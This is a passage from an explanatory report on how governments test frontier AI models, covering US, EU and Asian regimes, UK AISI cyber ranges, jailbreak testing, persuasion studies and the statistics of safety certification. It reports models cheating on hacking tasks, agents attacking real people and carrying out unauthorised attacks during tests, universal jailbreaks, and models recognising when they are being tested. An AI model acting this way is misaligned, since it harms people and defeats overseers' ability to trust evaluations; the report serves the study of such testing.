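Under Section 5, the order gives no one an enforceable right, so a citizen could not use it in court to make the government test a model. The order also depends on existing budgets, which the Congressional Research Service says leaves the funding of some tasks unclear. The Service also says the order does not settle what resources the benchmarking needs or who should do each part of the technical work.

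The same researchers list ways a voluntary system could miss dangerous models. Large developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find anything. A company that does take part may face more probing questions about its training data and model design, which is a reason to stay away. Ropes & Gray instead expects pressure to take part. Once most large developers participate, others may treat participation as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out could suffer for it even though the order allows it to. Both effects are possible, but firms with little reputation to protect in Washington are the most likely to resist informal pressure, and theirs may well be the models an official most wants to test.

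### A framework few people can read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the administration could publish the framework itself without declassifying anything.

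The next day, officials met leading companies, including Meta and Nvidia, at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covers the meeting and the discontent of smaller developers. By September, groups from both left and right were calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that developers of open-source models had largely missed out on the preview. Their complaint is partly commercial, because a company that knows the terms can plan a launch around the government's review, while a competitor has to guess.

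CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) called the revelation "very partly" complete in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

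Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, also argues that Trump is regulating AI after all, through secret rules about which models companies can release. Clause 3(c) counts against that, since it prevents the order from being the basis for a compulsory permit. But a voluntary framework can contain terms that a large government contractor would find hard to refuse. Outsiders cannot tell whether this one does without seeing the text.

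Keeping the benchmarks secret makes Liu's main objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, more serious. An official could reasonably keep the test questions secret, since publishing them would let developers train their models to the test and would show foreign governments which abilities worry the United States most. But this doesn't explain why the same person should write the standard and apply it.

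Besides recommending outside assessors, Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. A bank or utility currently cannot know what would qualify it for early access to the strongest models. That access is valuable and some competitors will not get it, so unpublished criteria leave room for favouritism, or at least the suspicion of it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The outside auditor could be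 useful, but the accord gives the government no power to act if a company ignores the auditor's findings. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Bills to put the center into law

The US center exists at the executive branch's discretion. A commerce secretary has already changed its name and purpose once. PBS News describes its staff as part of an independent division of the Commerce Department, but they now report informally to the White House. A statute could give the center a more stable mandate and budget.

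Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026; H.R. 9363) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. The bill would establish a center to support American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. It would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

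The committee's disagreement was about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, compared with the up to $10 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called his bill's figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on the number of specially recruited technical experts. Authorisation would not guarantee the money, because Congress decides spending in separate laws.

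The bill has not become law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The legislative tracker in FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee vote of 25 June as the latest action. If the bill does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

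Other proposals overlap with it. A broader House draft would give the center $300 million over three years and override some state AI laws, which drew criticism from civil society and labour groups, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In the Senate, S. 3952 would also create a center within NIST, with mostly voluntary standards and testing, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

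Some bills would do more than fund a tester. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and five cosponsors proposed in July, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also points to a proposed AI civil rights law, H.R. 6356, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. However, the bill with unanimous committee support mainly concerns the center's existence and budget.

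### Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Japan's law is closest to the British position in practice. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 gives companies a general duty to cooperate with government measures and lets officials investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but it sets no penalties. Japan's AI safety institute, which opened in 2024, publishes evaluation guides and works with companies that volunteer. Singapore has no general AI statute, and its institute, based at a university research centre, also concentrates on research and voluntary testing.

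South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks and to report the results to the science ministry. If officials suspect a breach, they can demand records, inspect premises and order the company to correct it. The Act also gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, but leaves enforcement to the ministry.

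The law's weakness is its penalty, a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would begin fining companies. A frontier developer can spend more than the maximum fine on computing in minutes. The public embarrassment of defying an order might hurt the developer more than the fine, depending on its business in South Korea.

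### The EU AI Office

The European Union combines testing with penalties. Its AI Act gives the European Commission sole authority to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models (Article 88), which it does through the AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Article 51). Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents (Articles 52 and 55). These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

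Suppose the AI Office learns that Osprey may help with chemical weapons. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the company's test records and other information it needs to judge compliance. If the records are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate Osprey itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert under Article 90. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests and can require access to Osprey through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.

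If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk up to €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine for breaching the main duties, but also for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information, so a company that blocks a test to avoid a bad result can still be fined.

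These powers are strong but do not create a licensing system, so Osprey's maker may release it in Europe without the AI Office's permission. The Act's separate system for high-risk uses, such as AI in medical devices, does require conformity assessment before sale. Developers run the regular evaluations themselves, and the office uses Article 92 when it has doubts about compliance or a particular risk, whereas UK AISI and the US center try to test models routinely before release. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratories abroad is largely beyond the Commission's reach, although some of the dangers that now worry UK AISI arise at that stage.

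It is too early to judge how well the powers work, so for now the wording of the Act is better evidence than its use. The powers are four months old, and before fining a company the Commission must send it preliminary findings and consider its reply. The company can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

### Whether testers and enforcers must be separate

The EU's AI Act gives the same institution the power to test models and enforce the rules, and companies cannot lawfully keep the testers out. Testing and enforcement therefore do not always have to be separate. Some older institutions also combine them. The European Central Bank, for example, examines large banks, relies heavily on their internal records and can fine them.

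A more modest version of the claim may still be right, because a law can force Osprey's maker to hand over records but can hardly force an engineer to mention an odd result that no official has asked about. Developers often agree to give American testers models with the safeguards removed. The Commission might be able to demand such a version under Article 92, but the Act doesn't explicitly mention one, and a company could argue in court that the Commission was asking it to build something new. Finding out whether the threat of fines makes developers less forthcoming would require comparing what the same company gives officials in London, Washington and Brussels about the same model, but most of that information is confidential.

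Testing can also be separated from punishment to different degrees. The Commission can hire outside experts to run a test while its own officials decide on penalties. South Korea puts its institute and its enforcement powers in different bodies. Under either arrangement, a government can punish developers without involving the testers in the decision, but the company will still know that the results may reach the officials who decide.

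The EU's powers may affect even countries whose own testers have no legal powers. Article 91 covers information that a developer holds, which seems to include a report that UK AISI sent the developer in confidence. If the Commission can obtain that report, the British government cannot promise a company with customers in the EU that a bad result will have no legal consequences.

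## Controlled tests: how state evaluators examine a model and what they have found

Developers test their own models before release, so a government tester is useful mainly if it learns something they missed or would not have disclosed. The institutes keep many of their reports confidential, but they publish enough for an outsider to follow the method. In one of the best-documented tests, in November 2026, UK AISI examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company network without human help.

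### One evaluation from start to finish

An institute first agrees with the developer which version of a model it will get, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. For this test, AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates the testing to 10–13 November. OpenAI published its safety findings for the model on 17 November, so the institute finished only days before the launch.

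The staff also have to choose a threat. For this test, which they called Zero Energy, they imagined an attack on a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped them build the company's simulated network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers, reviewed the design.

Then they build the tasks. AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. A narrow task checks a single skill, usually by having the model recover a hidden string of text from a small simulated system. A cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has made its tests progressively harder since 2023 to keep up with the models.

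In an earlier range, The Last Ones, the designers deliberately left a route for an attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure. Leaving out the route makes the test more realistic, but it also makes a failure harder to interpret, because nobody can be sure beforehand that a way in exists. If every model had failed, the institute could not have told whether the models were weak or the network was unusually secure.

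The next stage is elicitation, in which testers give the model suitable tools and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI found in 2026 that raising the token limit changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. Results also depend on the exact version of the model. In spring 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and, about a month later, a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's finding that the newer version completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

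Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each test. GPT-6.2 Astra got into the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs could still be partly luck, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time has about a one in fifteen chance of that result, but they are much stronger evidence than one success in a single run.

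Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline figure of a little over five hours comes from the single fastest run, which cost about $50.

Testers need something to compare a score with. For Zero Energy they used OpenAI's older models, so the test measures OpenAI's progress but not how it compares with its rivals. The institute also did not publish a human time for the test. Some journalists compared the five hours taken to pass the test with the five months taken to build it, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that these are different tasks.

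The institute does use human times for its narrow tasks. Staff assign each task the time a human expert would need, then work out how long a task a model can complete with, say, 80% reliability. In February 2026 they estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, their estimate had been eight months. The change raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The AI Security Institute calls such measures inexact, since AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily finish others that people find hard.

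The Zero Energy result has several limits. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network, so the test can't show whether the model would have escaped notice in a real company. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. They plan to test the two starting points separately next time. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI describes the result as a lower bound.

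Finally, the institute reports to the developer and to its own government, and sometimes to the public. AISI published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's launch. OpenAI had already concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework, so the institute did not reveal a danger the company had missed. Irregular, a private testing firm working with OpenAI, also tested this family of models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

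AISI confirmed OpenAI's rating using a network that OpenAI had not designed. Its staff also saw new behaviour from both Astra models in the institute's ranges. The models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses about it and testing them. Because the institute is part of the government, its warning quickly reached the people who defend real networks. The NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

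It is less clear that the test changed the model. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for customers who want fuller access. Those measures came after AISI's test, but one would also expect them from a company that had just rated its own model Critical. Without the private correspondence, an outsider can't tell how much the institute's result contributed.

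### Inspect, the testing software

AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, a software toolkit it wrote and released as open source in spring 2024. Anyone can download it, including developers, universities and other governments.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the problems and, usually, the correct answers. The solver specifies which instructions and tools the model gets, and how many tries and tokens it can use. The scorer marks the result by checking it against the answer or by having another AI model grade it. To test Osprey on fifty chemistry questions, for example, a tester would load the questions, give Osprey a calculator and a search tool, and let the scorer count the correct answers.

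Keeping the parts separate makes it easy to change one at a time. If Osprey's score rises when the tester changes only the solver, the gain is due to better elicitation. If the tester instead replaces only Osprey with an older model, the difference in scores reflects the models. AISI has also published dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect and a kit for running AI agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment meant to keep their actions from doing harm outside it.

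The software records each run, and testers need to read these records as well as the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had checked cheated on hacking tasks, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A scorer that only checks for the hidden string would count a cheat as a success. The institute has since released another tool, Transect, that helps staff follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

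AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after some of its agents acted against real people during a hacking test, an incident it disclosed in August 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around the end of September. Staff restricted agents' internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests. Some of these changes make the tests less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

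The American center also uses Inspect. When it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used the toolkit's standard agent with a limit of one million weighted tokens for its hacking puzzles, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). Shared software makes it easier for one government to repeat another's test if they also share the tasks and settings.

### Safeguards, and the faults that developers fixed

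To test safeguards, staff take the version customers will get, ask it for forbidden help in as many ways as they can think of, and record how often they succeed, how much effort it takes and how useful the answers are. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards on nearly any forbidden request. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems.

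Developers run such tests too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got through, and the score covers only the jailbreaks that OpenAI knew to include. An outside team is valuable because it will probably try others.

Safeguard tests have produced the clearest cases of developers making changes because of a government's findings. Besides the faults UK AISI found in GPT-5, OpenAI has described two that the American center found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Together, the two could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

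The British and American institutes began publishing joint tests in late 2024, reporting on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. They tested both models before release but published the results afterwards. They compared each model with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software development, using short tests that were modest compared with a cyber range. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and mostly succeeded. The tests mattered mainly as a precedent, because they showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model and publish the results.

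Developers act most readily on this kind of finding, which makes sense because an engineer can often block a particular jailbreak in days without making the model worse for honest customers. Nobody can remove hacking ability as cleanly, because it is closely related to the programming ability that customers pay for. If evaluators find a dangerous ability, the developer can restrict access to the model or strengthen its safeguards, but the ability usually remains.

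Evaluators also test whether a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This behaviour is harder to fix than a jailbreak because no outsider is tricking the model and filters on users' requests would not catch it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anybody can download an open-weight model and strip its safeguards. British officials therefore want to know how long a dangerous ability takes to reach open-weight models after it first appears in a closed model, which its developer can still control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the lag at four to seven months.

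Testers give an open model and a series of older closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the most similar results and count the months between the two release dates. The institute tested two Chinese models this way, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. The easiest tasks were for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest were for an expert with more than ten years of security experience.

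GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each model also made ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

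AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The evidence for that is fairly thin, because the earlier figures come from internal tests, the new ones come from two models, and the two estimates overlap. The institute treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

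Each estimate measures a gap that an open model has already closed, so a lag of four months in July did not mean that open models would match that month's best closed models by November. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen, and the institute said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat them.

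AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares a Chinese model released in October with an Anthropic model from June. The two performed similarly on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones, though neither completed the hardest. AISI concludes that the gap between downloadable models and the frontier has broadly held. That is only partly reassuring for a company defending its network, because the abilities that anyone can download have risen along with the frontier.

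Price also matters, because an attacker who can't afford to run a model gains little from downloading it. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek's model, although repeating an attack wouldn't achieve much if it stalled at the same point each time.

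The institute has tested models since 2023, so it can compare a new model with its rivals over time, which no single developer could easily do. Neither Chinese developer seems to have changed its model in response, and by then they could not have recalled the published copies.

Testers examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at an earlier stage. Moonshot launched the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the British and American institutes tested it together between those dates. They used 41 real flaws in widely used browser software and scored how far each model got towards exploiting them. Leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities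 Assessed* gives Kimi K3's score as 32.2% and adds that the model never reached the most serious level of exploitation, which the American models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial access to the network. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The safeguards did nothing to stop the model from helping with offensive hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published the parameters. The institutes had given their warning while the company could still have withheld them, but neither government had the power to make it wait.

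### The American tests of Chinese models

The US center has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In late 2025, NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the center's May 2026 evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall.

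The center uses tests from several fields and combines them into one estimate of ability. Some of its results, as NIST published them, were:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Programming, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Programming, the center's own test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
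| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the best American model in science and mathematics and far behind it in hacking. In programming, the gap is 7 points on the public test and 34 on PortBench, which the center built and has not made public. DeepSeek's supporters objected to the evaluation. Doolpa describes a popular online thread that called it a hit piece, and also reports the argument that unpublished tests are tilted against open-weight models because their developers cannot prepare for them.

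The table gives some reason to doubt that objection. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores 32 points lower on PortBench than on the public programming test, a slightly larger drop than DeepSeek's 30. PortBench seems simply to be harder, so it separates strong models from middling ones that score almost equally on the public test. And testers keep the questions secret precisely to rule out preparation.

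The critics still have reason to be wary of the center, which has a duty to support American industry as well as to evaluate models. The center says it committed to its tests before seeing any of DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, which is a good safeguard against choosing tests to suit the answer. It would be more convincing if it published its reports on American models as readily.

British and American testers also reached different figures for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on the center's combined measure, five months behind on UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and more than seven months behind on The Last Ones. These results don't contradict one another, because the tests measure different things, but a politician who quotes one of them as the overall Chinese lag leaves out much of the evidence.

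The center gave American buyers and officials a finding that DeepSeek is unlikely to have advertised. There is no sign that the evaluation led DeepSeek to change the model.

### Persuasion

A hacking test has a clear outcome because the model either gets into the network or doesn't, but measuring persuasion requires many people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The team came mainly from UK AISI, which supported the work, and the University of Oxford.

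In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows the average change in agreement relative to that group.

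| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The humans had a fair chance. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second round after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

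The AI seems to have won largely through speed. It answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. More worryingly, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

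In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by just under 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, and most voters would not give a campaign's chatbot that much attention.

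Developers had left a gap that this study could fill. OpenAI, for instance, stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its main safety framework in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models from four rival companies under the same conditions and against skilled humans, a comparison that a single developer would have had little commercial reason to make. They do not report that any company changed a model as a result. The models were already public, and it is hard to say what a company should have changed, since giving a lot of relevant information quickly is also one reason people use chatbots.

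## Studies of the tests themselves: what a result can establish

State testers can show convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability, because other experts can check the network it broke into or the answer it gave. A safety certificate would need evidence that the ability is absent, so an official would have to argue that testers looked for it, found nothing, and would probably have found it if it were there. Two short calculations give an estimate of how strong that argument is, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it is usually weaker than they imply.

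### What passing a test does to the odds

Suppose that one in ten new models could give real help with a chemical weapon. Testers find the ability in 70% of the models that have it, and raise a false alarm about 5% of the models that don't. Osprey passes. The chance that it has the ability anyway is about 3.4%, which is easiest to see by imagining 1,000 models:

- 100 models have the ability. Testers catch 70 of them and miss 30.
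- 900 models lack it. Testers wrongly flag 45 and pass 855.
- In total 885 models pass, and 30 of those are dangerous. 30 ÷ 885 is 3.4%.

The test was worth running, since it cut the risk from 10% to 3.4%. But the result depends heavily on the 70%:

| Dangerous models that testers catch | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
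| 95% | 0.6% |

The share of passing models that are dangerous also depends on how many new models have the ability to begin with. If half did, 24% of the models that passed the original test would be dangerous. An estimate based on last year's models is probably too low for this year's, because AI models keep improving.

These figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. Testers can measure how often their methods catch a dangerous ability only by trying them on a model they already know has it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them. Without that rate, nobody can say how strongly a pass indicates that a model lacks the ability.

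A failed test is easier to interpret. In the example, only 70 of the 115 models that fail (61%) are dangerous, but testers can check a failure by asking a chemist whether Osprey's instructions would work. They have nothing comparable to check when a model passes. A government could therefore have good grounds to block a model that fails without having good grounds to certify one that passes.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

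Some faults show up only occasionally. Osprey might answer one in 100,000 requests for weapons instructions and refuse the rest. If people sent it a million such requests in a year, it would answer about ten.

Suppose testers make n separate requests and Osprey refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

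(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, credits earlier work, including Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article, for bounds of this kind.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial results in a failure, they need about 474,000 trials in total.

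Public safety tests are far smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items in the version used. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, so a perfect result on it shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 requests would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25 and the answers within each group are only modestly correlated, the set provides as much information as about 29% as many independent prompts. The test would then need roughly a million trials instead of 300,000.

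Testers can draw conclusions only about the kind of request they sampled, even after a million clean trials. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote in an unusual code, a fault discovered only after release. Testers could have missed it however many requests they sent in plain English. Kaur also compared the prompts in two popular safety tests with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. But the real requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how closely the tests resemble what attackers write.

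Skilled attackers can learn more with far fewer attempts. Kaur describes a team that can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this team fails against Osprey, the odds that Osprey is unsafe fall ninefold. With a fixed list of prompts, an institute would need about 4,400 clean results for the same evidence about a fault that appears once in 1,000 requests. This is a strong argument for the expert attacks that the British and American institutes use. But a hundred attempts by one team, each building on the last, count as only one trial, and the institute has to start again with different people to get a second.

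### Scores that rise with effort

The share of dangerous models that testers catch depends on how much effort they put into elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that effort matters. The UK AISI team tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They gave the models far more tokens than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly and, in some runs, told them whether each answer was right.

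The effect of a higher token limit varied widely among benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 percentage points. The gain was the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects, when the limit rose from 64,000 to 5 million. On a programming benchmark and a medical one, the extra tokens added only 0.3 points. The gains also differed greatly among models, and the FrontierMath result comes from just 12 problems.

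The hacking results matter most for certification. The team had data for ten models on 71 narrow tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and every model's score was still rising at the limit. The scores are therefore lower bounds on ability, whereas an official would need an upper bound to certify that a model can't do something. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate each generation by more than the last.

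Raising a model's token limit doesn't always improve its results. In a joint exercise by several institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, doubled one model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens on hacking tasks and saw almost no improvement. The model often used up its tokens without getting closer to a solution. Testers can't tell in advance whether a higher limit will help, so they have to do the long runs to find out whether the short ones were enough.

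*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A certificate would therefore have to state the testers' budget and tools, and even an accurate one could offer little protection from a criminal with more money.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better in tests than with real users, a good test result may be weak evidence of how it will act after release. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included two researchers from UK AISI, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the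 time and the best about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, which came from three companies, each company's newest did best.

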